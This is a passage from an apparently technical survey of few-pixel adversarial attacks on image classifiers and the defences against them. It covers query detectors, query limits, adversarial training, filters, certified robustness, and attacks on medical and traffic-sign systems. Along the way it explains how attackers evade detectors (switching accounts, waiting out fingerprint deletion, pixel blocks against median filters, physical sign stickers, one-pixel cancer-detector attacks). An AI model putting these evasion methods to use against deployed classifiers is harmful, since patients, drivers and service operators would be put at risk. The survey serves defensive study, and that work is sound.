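There is less evidence on adaptive attacks. Javeri and colleagues tried averaging and the adaptive attack designed for AAA against a vision transformer, and took the better result for each defence. The attacks succeeded least often against gradient confusion, at 30.1%, compared with 36.2% for random logit scaling and 40.5% for AAA. However, one of their ordinary Square attacks had already reached 33.8% against gradient confusion on the same type of network. The two adaptive attacks were designed for other defences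 and apparently wasted queries on this one. Nobody can say how well gradient confusion resists adaptive attacks until someone designs one for it, preferably someone outside the university group in Tehran that produced both gradient confusion and random logit scaling.

Gradient confusion adds about 15% to the computing time per reply and returns the least accurate confidences of the five defences compared. On ImageNet, the changes to all the confidences in a reply added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling. Confidences sum to 1, so if only the winning class lost confidence, it would lose half of that total, and a true confidence of 90% would appear as 61%. The defence leaves the label unchanged, so, like random scaling and AAA, it gives no protection against label-only attacks.

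### Recognising a search in progress

Detecting the search itself works against label-only attacks too, because they also send long runs of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers rarely do.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) stored compressed versions of each customer's recent queries, using a neural network that placed similar pictures close together. If a new query was too close to several earlier ones, the service cancelled the account. They set the threshold so that random photographs from the training data would trigger it 0.1% of the time, and said that a real service might need a lower rate.

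An attacker with many accounts can evade a defence that compares each query only with others from the same account. Li and colleagues found that this method typically needed 52 to 54 queries to recognise an attack. An attacker could open a new account after each ban, or switch accounts before being detected, and finish the attack as if there were no defence. Comparing each query with those from all accounts would solve the problem, but with a million stored images it took 12 seconds per query.

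Their own system, Blacklight, makes this comparison fast enough to use:

1. Add a secret random pattern to a copy of the picture and round its colour values coarsely, in steps of 50, so that tiny changes usually disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row and slide a window along it. The window covers 20 values for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet.
3. Turn the contents of each window into a code with a one-way hash, a function that gives a completely different code if any value changes and that nobody can practically reverse.
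4. Keep the 50 codes with the highest numbers as the picture's fingerprint.
5. Compare the fingerprint with all stored ones. If it shares more than 25 codes with any of them, flag the query as part of an attack and refuse to answer it.

The classifier itself receives the original picture. The table compares the two systems on CIFAR-10 under eight dense attacks in which the attacker keeps changing accounts.

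| | Stateful Detection | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Queries before the first detection (average) | 52 to 54 | 2 to 8, or 25 for the Boundary Attack |
| Share of attack queries detected | 1.0% to 2.1% | 96.8% to 99.4%, or 64.4% for the Boundary Attack |
| Attack success rate | 85% to 100% | 0% |
| Time per query with a million stored | 12 seconds | 4 to 8 milliseconds |

Blacklight also detected every attack on the three other image datasets, and no attacker who kept querying after refusals succeeded within 100,000 queries. Each fingerprint is 1.6 kilobytes, so a million need about 2 gigabytes. A service the size of Facebook, which processes 300 million images a day according to Li and colleagues, would accumulate roughly 600 gigabytes of fingerprints per day until it deleted the old ones.

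None of the eight attacks changed scattered single pixels, but Blacklight's design would probably make such attacks easy to catch. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 windows, and changing one pixel affects at most 22 windows if its three colour values are stored side by side. When a random search swaps one pixel for another, two pixels change and at least 3,009 codes stay the same, so the two fingerprints should share about 49 of their 50 codes. Even pictures that differ in 20 pixels should share about 40, well above the limit of 25. In the closest real test, Blacklight detected every run of a Sparse-RS variant that places a solid patch on the picture.

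Some honest customers also send similar pictures. Li and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for 20 objects, and Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of the photographs on average. It wrongly flagged 1.74% of frames from YouTube videos. The researchers had removed exact duplicates first, so a service that often receives the same popular picture would need to handle duplicates separately. At 300 million images a day, a rate of 0.37% would mean about 1.1 million refusals daily. Li and colleagues chose to refuse individual queries partly because this does much less harm than closing an account.

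Keeping records also raises a privacy question. Chen and colleagues warn against storing customers' pictures longer than necessary, and both systems avoid keeping full copies. Blacklight's one-way codes reveal less than a picture would, but they can still be used to tell that someone has sent a very similar picture before.

### Adaptive attacks on the detectors

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how Blacklight works. Those who knew its main settings, but not its secret pattern, had no success in 100,000 queries. Their queries escaped detection but differed so much from each other that the replies no longer helped the search. When Blacklight ran without the secret pattern, attackers succeeded in up to 25% of cases.

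Allowing more visible changes helped the attacker. When two of the label-only attacks could alter CIFAR-10 pictures four times as much as usual, Blacklight's detection rate was only 40%. Lowering the limit from 25 shared codes to 15 raised the rate to 95% for one attack but left it at 40% for the other, and false alarms rose from almost none to 0.74%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) derives mathematical bounds on the trade-off between detection and false alarms, and finds the same trade-off across several datasets and defences.

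Another weakness is that the service can't keep fingerprints for ever, so an attacker who waited for each deletion could eventually finish. With daily deletions, the fastest attack in the tests would have taken about three years, but the quickest sparse attacks, which need only a few dozen queries, might take weeks.

A year later, outside researchers reported in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against recent detectors, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, within reasonable query budgets. Blacklight's near-perfect results therefore apply only to attackers who use existing methods or the adaptations its inventors considered. The detector is still useful, since many attackers would probably start with published software, but a company should not rely on it to stop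 a specialist.

### Query limits and costly mistakes

A plain limit on queries needs no similarity test. In the sparse test on Google Cloud Vision, BruSLeAttack used about 1,590 queries per picture. With a limit of 100 per account per day, the attacker would need 16 days or 16 accounts for each picture. Chen and colleagues suggest making accounts harder to open, for example by requiring a credit card or phone number. The limit hurts large honest customers most, because a business that labels thousands of product photographs looks much like an attacker if the service only counts queries. A limit low enough to stop the quickest sparse attacks, which need about 25 queries, would make most paid services useless.

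An upload filter can be stricter because some of its answers are suspicious in themselves. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied attackers who want to get a forbidden picture past such a filter. A query counts as flagged here if the classifier recognises the picture as forbidden, whether or not it resembles earlier ones. Flagged uploads can lead to a ban, while harmless ones attract little attention, and Facebook lets users upload 1,000 pictures to an album at once. The cost of an attack is then

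total queries × basic cost + flagged queries × cost of being flagged.

RayS, a dense label-only attack, needed a median of 328 queries on ImageNet, of which 244 returned the label the attacker wanted to avoid. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the attack costs 49 cents. If each of those 244 queries is flagged and forces the attacker to buy a new account for $1, the cost rises to about $244. In all the attacks measured, at least half of the queries would have been flagged.

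The same calculation suggests that sparse attacks would fare badly. A score-based search such as Sparse-RS stops at the first wrong label, so a filter would flag every query except the last. In the ten-pixel label-only example from an earlier section, five of the nine queries returned "dog", the label the attacker was trying to avoid.

Attackers can adapt to these costs. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to use more harmless queries and fewer flagged ones, which cut the flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. For RayS the factor was 2.1 to 2.5, which would lower the $244 to roughly $100 to $120. Their version also got past a commercial detector of indecent images with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original. Another redesigned attack cut its flagged queries by less than half but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many harmless ones. That saves money only if a flagged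 query costs around 1,000 times as much as a harmless one. A limit on total queries would also stop this attack, so making flagged queries expensive and limiting total queries work better together than separately.

Bans also put honest users at risk, because every filter makes mistakes. If a filter repeatedly misjudges someone's harmless photographs, that person could lose their account without having broken any rule.

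### Attacks that send only one picture

A transfer attack avoids all of these defences because the service receives only the finished picture. There is no search for false scores to mislead, no series of queries to limit, and no similar earlier query to detect. Input noise is still added to the finished picture, but it is faint compared with the changes in a sparse attack. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors can't stop transfer attacks, and propose combining them with adversarial training.

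Training the surrogate may require queries, but Papernot and colleagues' substitute training method needs only labels, so false confidence scores would not disrupt it.

This gap matters less for few-pixel attacks than for dense ones, which transfer better between networks. A company that detects repeated queries may therefore stop most few-pixel attacks but remain exposed to dense ones.

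## Trials of training methods and mathematical guarantees

A company can also try to remove the errors from the classifier itself, which would help even against an attacker who sends only one picture. It can train the network on attacked pictures, clean pictures before classifying them, or prove that no change within a set limit will alter the label.

### Adversarial training

In 2016 Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan added attacked pictures to the training data and gained only 1% to 2% in resistance. The usual form of adversarial training today attacks the network again and again while it learns:

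1. Take a small batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Attack each picture, using the network's present weights.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network labels the attacked pictures correctly.
4. Repeat with the next batch. The weights have changed, so the old attacks may no longer work and the trainer has to compute new ones.

The attack in step 2 runs for every batch, so it must be both fast and strong. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) presents the gradient attack sPGD, designed partly for this purpose. It gives every pixel a new colour and a priority, uses the gradient to adjust both, and applies the colours only at the k pixels with the highest priority. Twenty steps of sPGD per batch were enough for training, while Sparse-RS was too weak to train on with the same number of steps.

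Of the two resulting methods, sparse adversarial training (sAT) rewards correct labels on the attacked pictures, while sTRADES rewards correct labels on the original pictures and penalises changes in the network's confidences under attack. Both methods let attacks change more pixels in training than in testing (120 instead of 20 on CIFAR-10).

Zhong and Liu compared these networks with others on CIFAR-10, allowing attacks to change up to 20 pixels per image. They counted a network as failing on an image if Sparse-RS or either of two versions of sPGD succeeded.

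| Attacks used in training | Networks | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Dense, each value moves by at most 8/255 | 4 | 84.6% to 92.4% | 5.3% to 6.7% |
| Dense, limited straight-line distance | 4 | 89.8% to 95.2% | 4.9% to 14.1% |
| Limited sum of all changes | 2 | 76.2% to 80.7% | 16.8% to 16.9% |
| Sparse, with the older PGD₀ attack | 2 | 77.5% to 90.0% | 2.4% to 4.5% |
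| Sparse, sAT | 1 | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| Sparse, sTRADES | 1 | 89.8% | 61.7% |

Training against dense attacks helps only a little when the attacker can change any 20 pixels. Training against attacks that limit the sum of all changes works somewhat better, probably because such attacks often concentrate on a few pixels. A network trained on scattered pixels is weaker against other shapes. When the attacker could place a solid 5-by-5-pixel patch, the robust accuracy of the sTRADES network fell to 26.7%, compared with 55.9% for a network trained on such patches.

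### Robust accuracy by pixel budget

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a later test on 13 CIFAR-10 configurations (12 networks, one of them at two pixel budgets) and five ImageNet networks, with 10,000 steps or queries per attack. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Sparse-RS, which an outsider could run against any service that returns scores. The two dense-trained networks in the table are examples from a group of nine.

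| Network | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels | 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.8% | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| Dense-trained, small change per value | 45.5% | 24.9% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| Dense-trained, small distance | 63.6% | 38.1% | 20.7% | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| sAT | 73.0% | 59.2% | 47.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |
| sTRADES | – | – | – | 61.4% | – |

Dense training helps more than the 20-pixel results alone suggest. Against attacks that change five pixels, it raised robust accuracy from 6.8% to between 45% and 64%. The benefit shrinks as attacks are allowed to change more pixels, and at 30 pixels even the sAT model misclassifies most images.

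None of the five ImageNet networks was trained on sparse attacks. In each cell below, the first figure is for Sparse-RS and the second is for the paper's own gradient-guided attack.

| ImageNet network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 20.0% / 17.2% | 5.3% / 3.3% | 1.7% / 0.9% |
| ResNet-18, dense-trained | 12.7% / 10.5% | 6.5% / 4.0% | 4.1% / 1.3% |
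| ResNet-50, dense-trained (Salman) | 19.8% / 20.3% | 9.5% / 7.7% | 5.7% / 3.0% |
| ResNet-50, dense-trained (Wong) | 17.9% / 16.9% | 9.3% / 6.7% | 6.8% / 3.4% |
| XCiT-S12, a transformer, dense-trained | 51.2% / 44.6% | 40.3% / 26.4% | 34.0% / 14.5% |

Dense training gave the ResNets almost no protection against 20-pixel attacks. The transformer held up much better, but it is the only one in the test, so either its design or its training recipe could be the reason. Keeping the weights secret matters most for the transformer. With 100 pixels, an attacker without the gradient failed on 34.0% of the pictures, and one with it failed on 14.5%. On the sAT network at 20 pixels, the figures were 35.2% and 34.8%, so publishing the weights would hardly have helped this attacker.

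### Gradient masking

On the sparse-trained networks sAT and sTRADES, the usual gradient attack did far worse than Sparse-RS, which uses only the model's scores. The two versions of the gradient attack, sPGD, left 75% to 84% of the pictures correctly classified, while Sparse-RS left 35% to 61%. The gradient attack has full access to the model, so it should do at least as well as an attack without it.

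This is gradient masking, in which the errors remain but the gradient leads away from them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured the effect directly. On most dense-trained CIFAR-10 networks, the effect of a pixel change predicted from the gradient had a weak positive correlation with the actual effect. On sAT and sTRADES the correlation was negative, at −0.29 and −0.13. In the first 100 steps, changes proposed using the gradient lowered the margin only 0.6 times as often as random ones.

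A plausible cause is that both networks trained against sPGD. Such training can make the pixels that sPGD picks harmless while leaving others dangerous. The PGD₀ networks in the first table show the same pattern. Their robust accuracies were 56.0% and 61.1% under PGD₀, but 2.9% and 4.9% under Sparse-RS.

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports the most extreme case. To save time, the researchers trained an sAT network on attacks of one step instead of 20. The network's accuracy rose from 77.5% on ordinary pictures to 90.4% on pictures altered by the one-step attack, but its robust accuracy under the full set of attacks was 0.0%. When the researchers applied the one-step changes at reduced strength, accuracy never dropped below 69%. They concluded that the network had learned to withstand changes of any strength in the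 places the one-step attack altered, but had no defence against changes elsewhere.

A company can overestimate its model's robustness if it assumes that, because it has the weights, a gradient attack is the hardest test available. On the sAT network, that attack would have left more than twice the robust accuracy that an outsider with 10,000 queries would have left. Other gradient-based attacks would not have corrected the mistake, since PGD₀ left 75.7% and the newer σ-zero left 78.4%. The company therefore needs to run black-box attacks too, preferably including a search that combines gradients with query results. On sTRADES, the gradient-guided search with greedy acceptance reduced robust accuracy to 58.0%, compared with 61.4% for Sparse-RS. Its designers consider the reason an open question, because none of their measurements of single changes on that network favours the gradient.

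Even a good set of attacks gives only an upper limit on robustness. Counting every image that any of the main attacks broke lowers robust accuracy to 31.9% for sAT and 56.3% for sTRADES, and a better search may lower both further.

### What the training costs

Adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, so users would see more errors even if nobody attacked the service. On CIFAR-10, the ordinarily trained network mislabelled 6.1% of unaltered pictures, compared with 10.2% for sTRADES and 15.5% for sAT. On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, the sAT network was instead slightly more accurate than the ordinarily trained one (86.2% against 83.0%), though on only 500 pictures.

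Training also takes much longer, because 20 attack steps require roughly 20 extra passes through the network for every update of the weights. Zhong and colleagues timed the methods on a single graphics processor:

| Method | CIFAR-10: time | Ordinary | Robust, 20 pixels | ImageNet-100: time | Ordinary | Robust, 200 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 36.2% | 325 h | 86.2% | 61.2% |
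| sTRADES | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% | 359 h | 84.8% | 75.8% |
| Improved one-step training | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% | 44 h | 82.4% | 72.4% |

The last row shows their repaired version of one-step training. It adds random noise to the pictures, uses the two-part reward of sTRADES and replaces hard targets ("dog, 100%") with softer ones based on the network's own earlier predictions. The soft targets helped most in preventing the collapse to zero. The method reduces computation enough to make sparse training practical for a mid-sized model, but it lowers ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by another seven points compared with sTRADES.

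### Image filters

Filtering is much cheaper, since it needs no new training. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3 by 3 square around it. Suppose a white speck of 255 sits among grey neighbours:

```
 50   52   51
 53  255   49      sorted: 49 50 50 51 [52] 52 53 54 255
 50   54   52
```

The filter removes the speck by changing its value to 52. An isolated changed pixel can shift the middle value only to the next value in the sorted list, so the filter removes nearly all of the damage from one-pixel attacks and from sparse attacks that change scattered pixels.

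A black-box attacker does not have to know that the filter exists, because every query passes through it and the replies reflect its effect. However, a search that swaps single pixels would produce almost no change in the scores and would probably get stuck. The attacker can change pixels in blocks instead. For a pixel to be white after filtering, at least five of the nine pixels in its square must be white beforehand. In a solid white block of 4 by 5 pixels, only the four corners fail this test, so the other 16 pixels stay white. The attacker can no longer spread the pixels out freely, which may raise the number needed, but tests by Gupta and colleagues showed that patches can work well on unfiltered networks.

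A median filter with a larger window removes larger blocks of altered pixels but also more of the image's detail. Even a 3 by 3 window erases a line one pixel wide, because the line fills only three of the nine positions. This loss matters much more in a 32 by 32 pixel image than in a large photograph. A median filter is a reasonable first defense against published sparse attacks, but it guarantees no protection against an attacker who alters blocks of pixels.

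### Randomized ablation

Certified robustness avoids the cycle of new attacks and new defences. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain it by having a network classify many copies of each uploaded image. Each copy shows only a small random set of pixels and marks the rest as missing. The class predicted for the most copies becomes the label.

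A changed pixel can influence only the copies that show it. Take a CIFAR-10 picture of 1,024 pixels, with 50 kept in each copy and 5 changed by an attacker. The chance that a copy shows none of the changed pixels is

```
974/1,024 × 973/1,023 × 972/1,022 × 971/1,021 × 970/1,020 ≈ 0.778
```

So about 78% of the copies look exactly as they did before the attack and vote as before. In the worst case, the other 22.2% all switch from the winning class to the same rival. If the winner's share was p, it keeps at least p − 0.222, and no rival can have more than 1 − p + 0.222. The winner is safe if

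p − 0.222 > 1 − p + 0.222, which means p > 0.722.

The argument does not depend on how the attacker chose the pixels or what the attacker knew, so it holds equally against an attacker who has the weights. Gradient masking cannot affect it either.

The service can't classify every possible copy, so it estimates p from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. With 1,000 copies and 95% confidence, the classifier would have to assign about 745 to the winning class to show that the class's true share exceeds 0.722. Each upload then takes 1,000 times as much computing as before.

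The number of kept pixels sets a hard limit on how many changed pixels the method can certify against. With 50 kept, at least one of 14 changed pixels would appear in more than half of the copies, so no certificate would be possible even if the vote was unanimous. Keeping fewer pixels raises the limit but makes the copies harder to recognise. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), a follow-up by the same pair, reports this trade-off on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 85.70% with 150 pixels kept and 68.28% with 25 kept. With 25 kept, the method could certify 13.28% of the pictures against 25 changed pixels, but with 50 or more kept it could certify none, as the calculation predicts.

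Researchers often compare such methods by the median certified radius, which *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) defines as the largest budget at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. Levine and Feizi report a median of 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 4 and 1 for an earlier method based on random noise. These guarantees are conservative, since attacks on the MNIST classifier needed a median of 31 pixels, almost four times the certified figure. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also describes the original guarantees as often loose, especially for larger budgets, and notes that other researchers have since improved them.

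The guarantee holds against any attack that changes up to 16 pixels of a full-size photograph. That is only 0.03% of the picture, and the sparse attacks on ImageNet described above change 20 to 100 pixels.

### Exact proofs for a few pixels

Randomized ablation replaces the classifier with a vote. Dana Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues at the Technion in Israel instead try to prove that an ordinary network gives a particular picture the same label no matter which few pixels an attacker changes. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, which makes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels, 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ sets of six, too many to check one by one.

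The group's method, which Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, developed into a program called CoVerD, checks many sets together:

1. Choose blocks of pixels so that every possible set of t pixels lies inside at least one block.
2. For each block, let all of its pixels take any values at once and calculate how low the margin could fall.
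3. If the margin stays above zero, every set inside the block is safe.
4. If not, divide the block into smaller overlapping ones that still cover all its sets, and check those.
5. If a block of only t pixels still fails, pass it to a slower exact solver, which either proves it safe or finds an adversarial example.

Shapira and colleagues illustrate the idea with seven points and t = 2. If the points are pixels A to G, they form 21 pairs, but seven blocks of three contain every pair exactly once: ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, AEF, BFG and ACG. The reduction is far larger for real pictures, because the program can often prove a block of dozens of pixels safe at once.

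CoVerD chooses better blocks than the group's earlier program, Calzone, and was on average 2.8 times as fast for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. It also proved some pictures safe against changes to six pixels within 42 minutes. Calzone did not attempt six pixels.

Step 2 is stricter than necessary, since it allows every pixel in a block to change although the attacker may change only t. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, fixed this by adding up only the t most damaging contributions. In the four-pixel picture from the first section, the "dog" score leads "cat" by 534.7. At their worst values, the four pixels could reduce this lead by 72.8, 415.8, 48 and 506. If all four may change, the lead falls to −507.9 and the proof fails. If only one may change, the lead over "cat" is at least 534.7 − 506 = 28.7 and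 the lead over "ship" is at least 134.6, so no one-pixel change can alter the label.

The bound is exact for this linear classifier. A deep network also has non-linear steps, which the program encloses between straight lines, and the bound gets looser with each layer. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the new bound alone could not prove any picture safe against one changed pixel, although Calzone had shown that 61 of the 70 correctly classified pictures were safe. Inside CoVerD, where it handles only one block at a time, the bound cut running times on the hardest tests by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07. Those tests used eight graphics processors and allowed up to five hours per picture.

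*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest program, which comes from a different team, at Simon Fraser University in Canada. The program also checks groups of pixel sets, but a group may fix the positions of only some of the changed pixels and leave the others free to lie anywhere. If such a group fails the check, the program fixes one more pixel or narrows the choice. It first tests a sample of groups to estimate which way of dividing the problem will be quickest. The table gives some of the results, from four graphics processors with a limit of 30 minutes per picture, or an hour for the largest network.

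| Pictures | Neurons | Changed pixels | Pictures with no known attack | Proved safe | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 384 | 5 | 73 | 70 | 5 s |
| MNIST | 384 | 6 | 61 | 49 | 54 s |
| MNIST | 3,604 | 5 | 67 | 67 | 49 s |
| MNIST | 3,604 | 6 | 62 | 55 | 131 s |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 4,504 | 5 | 54 | 32 | 305 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4,504 | 6 | 47 | 4 | 602 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,852 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 302 s |
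| MNIST | 34,688 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 793 s |

The last two rows start from only 10 pictures and the others from 100. For the MNIST network with 3,604 neurons, five-pixel robustness is now settled for all 100 test pictures. The network mislabelled 6 before any attack, successful attacks exist for 27, and proofs show that the remaining 67 are robust.

Across the 11 networks tested at five pixels, Deng and colleagues' new program proved 641 of 740 candidate pictures (87%) safe. CoVerD with the tighter bound proved 375 safe and the original CoVerD 100, though both might have proved more if given the five hours that their designers allowed. At six pixels, the new program's share drops to 57%.

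### The distance to large models

Nobody has scaled exact few-pixel proofs to networks near the size of a commercial model. The largest network in the table has 34,688 neurons, while the first layer of a ResNet-50 alone produces 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 values per image, and many layers follow. The number of pixel sets grows even faster. A 224 by 224 image has about 2.6 × 10²¹ sets of five pixels, a billion times as many as an MNIST digit. Colour adds difficulty because three changed pixels mean nine changed values, and the CIFAR-10 tests go no further than three pixels.

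A faster program would still produce a proof for only one picture at a time. A company could run it on a sample of pictures before releasing a model, but a service that receives new photographs every second could not wait minutes for each proof. Randomized ablation works during normal use and on ImageNet, but it requires many classifications per upload and lowers accuracy.

An exact proof also requires the weights. The owner of a secret model can produce the proof, but customers cannot check it unless the owner gives an outside examiner access to the model.

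## Medical and driving systems: tests and design requirements

Exact proofs of robustness do not yet work for networks as large as the ones hospitals and car makers use, so most of the evidence about safety-critical systems comes from attacks on them. Researchers have fooled a cancer detector by changing single pixels. Successful attacks on vehicles mostly used stickers, projected patterns or other objects in the scene, because an attacker can rarely access the image file inside a car.

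### Altered files and altered objects

An attacker who alters an image file between the sensor and the model can set the exact value of a single pixel. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, Gupta and Passerone (2026) classify tampering with data on its way through the system as a man-in-the-middle attack and list it separately from evasion, although both target the model's input. They also divide attackers by type of access: physical (reaching exposed sensors or objects near the vehicle), remote (manipulating signals or transmitted data) and privileged (changing stored data, software or settings). Changing one pixel inside a car's computer usually takes remote or privileged access, while putting a sticker on a road sign takes only physical access.

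A printed mark also has to survive distance, blur and resampling. The width of an object in a camera image is roughly

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance.

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a STOP sign 75 cm wide is 75 pixels wide at a distance of 10 metres and 15 pixels wide at 50 metres. A dot one centimetre wide covers about one pixel at 10 metres, but only about 4% of a pixel's area at 50 metres. At that distance, a white dot on a black background would raise the pixel's value from 0 to about 10 out of 255. Physical attacks therefore use larger patches and patterns that still work when the camera blurs or shrinks them.

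A physical one-pixel attack is possible if the pixel covers a large enough area of the object. If a sign-recognition system shrinks every sign to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, one input pixel corresponds to a square about 2.3 cm wide on the sign, which anyone could print. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* cites a physical attack on traffic-sign recognition that succeeded 25% of the time at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees.

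Attackers can use light instead of paint to make a classifier misread a road sign. Gupta and Passerone describe researchers who used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80 km/h. Another group made reflective patches that take effect only when a car's own headlights shine on them at night.

| System | Altered file | Altered object or scene |
|---|---|---|
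| Tissue-slide classifier | Exposed between scanner and model | Hard, since the attacker would have to mark the slide itself |
| Classifier for uploaded skin photographs | Exposed, since the sender controls the file | Possible, with a mark on the skin |
| Chest X-ray classifier | Exposed between X-ray machine and model | Hard, since ink does not show up on an X-ray |
| Traffic-sign reader in a car | Requires access to the car's electronics | Exposed to stickers, posters and light |
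| Two-camera distance measurement | Requires access to the vehicle's electronics | Exposed to repeated patterns |

### A cancer detector and a yellow pixel

In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) attacked IBM's MAX breast cancer detector, a neural network that looks for mitosis (cell division) in microscope images of tissue. Many dividing cells suggest a fast-growing tumour. The images came from TUPAC16, a 2016 research competition with 500 digitised slides. A script cut the slides into 64-by-64-pixel colour tiles.

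The attack was score-based, using the single number the detector returned for each tile, its confidence that the tile showed mitosis. The researchers ran the detector themselves and its code was public, so they only simulated an attack on a secret model. They used differential evolution, as in the original one-pixel attack, with 200 candidates and up to 100 generations. They attacked only tiles with mitosis that scored at least 0.9 and normal tiles that scored at most 0.1.

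| | Hiding mitosis | Inventing mitosis |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles attacked | 5,343 | 80,725 |
| Searches that stalled after the first 200 candidates | 1,594 | 80,520 |
| Score crossed 0.5 | 3,407 | 173 |
| Success rate, stalled searches left out | 91% | 84% |
| Success rate, all tiles | 64% | 0.2% |
| Score crossed 0.05 or 0.95 | 895 | 0 |

The paper's best-known success rate, 91%, excludes searches that stalled. A stalled search is a failed attack, so 64% is the fairer figure. The software stopped a search when the candidates' scores were almost identical, so none of the 200 random pixels had made much difference. Lowering the stopping threshold did not produce more successes.

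Changing one pixel could often make the network miss a dividing cell, but almost never made it detect one that wasn't there. Korpihalkola and colleagues suspect that the network associates mitosis with large dark blobs, which cannot be created by changing a single pixel. Missed dividing cells are also more dangerous for the patient than false detections, because they can make a fast-growing tumour seem slower-growing.

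When hiding mitosis, searches that did not stall ran for an average of 44 generations. Including the starting candidates, that is about 200 × 45 = 9,000 queries per tile, which is a lot to send to a monitored service but easy to run on a copy of the detector.

The researchers write that one changed pixel can reverse the automatic diagnosis, but they showed this only for single tiles. A slide contains many tiles, and a proliferation score depends on the total number of dividing cells across them. Hiding ten cells would take ten altered tiles and around 90,000 queries. The labelled tiles also came from the competition's training set, so the detector was probably trained on many of them, and results on new patients might differ.

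The altered pixels were easy to see because the most common colour was pure yellow, which stands out against stained tissue. Korpihalkola and colleagues expect such pixels to be easy to defend against, and a median filter would remove most of them. They also point out that an attacker could insert the pixel just before the analysis, so a pathologist looking at the original slide would never see it.

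### Other medical images

In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023) tried the attack on larger images and more kinds of disease. They trained ResNet-50 networks on skin photographs, chest X-rays and eye scans, all resized to 224 by 224 pixels, then changed one or a few pixels using the networks' confidence scores. With 100 candidates and up to 100 generations, a search could take about 10,000 queries. They report that they could turn most of the medical images into adversarial examples.

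Chest X-rays posed a new problem because one image can show several diseases, and an attack that lowers the score for one may leave the rest of the diagnosis intact. Tsai and colleagues wrote the correct diagnosis as a list, with 1 for each disease present and −1 for each one absent, and rescaled the network's confidences to the same range. They then searched for changes to the image that would minimize the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

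Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia but neither fluid nor a nodule. The correct list is (1, −1, −1). Here is how a changed pixel could affect the similarity:

```
                 confidences         rescaled              similarity
before attack    0.9, 0.2, 0.1       0.8, −0.6, −0.8       0.99
after attack     0.4, 0.2, 0.6      −0.2, −0.6,  0.2       0.17
```

The network now misses the pneumonia and reports a nodule, and the search has one number that reflects both errors.

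Other medical results vary too widely for one success rate to describe the field. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* reports that, in a study of lung scans by Paul and colleagues, one-pixel attacks lowered a network's accuracy by only 2% to 3%, while a dense attack with full access to the network lowered it by 36%. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* lists a ResNet-50 whose accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, which means the attack succeeded on about 22% of the pictures the network had labelled correctly. The review also cites a success rate of around 90% on a set of small medical images, where the attack worked less well on greyscale pictures than on colour ones. The review's second-hand figures need some care, since it wrongly describes the colour tiles in the breast cancer test as greyscale.

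Much of the difference probably comes from image size, the number of classes and how close the images were to a wrong label before the attack. Some common types of scan have also had few tests. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes attack research on chest X-rays as still comparatively limited. Most of the attacks it lists use the network's gradient, so they are weak evidence of what an outsider could do.

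Tsai and colleagues and the breast cancer researchers both warn that a faulty sensor or a transmission error could have the same effect as an attack. Such faults do happen, but they change a pixel more or less at random, while an attack tries thousands of pixels and keeps the most damaging. In the searches that stalled, on 30% of the tiles with mitosis and nearly all the normal ones, 200 random pixels barely changed the score.

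### Traffic signs in commercial cars

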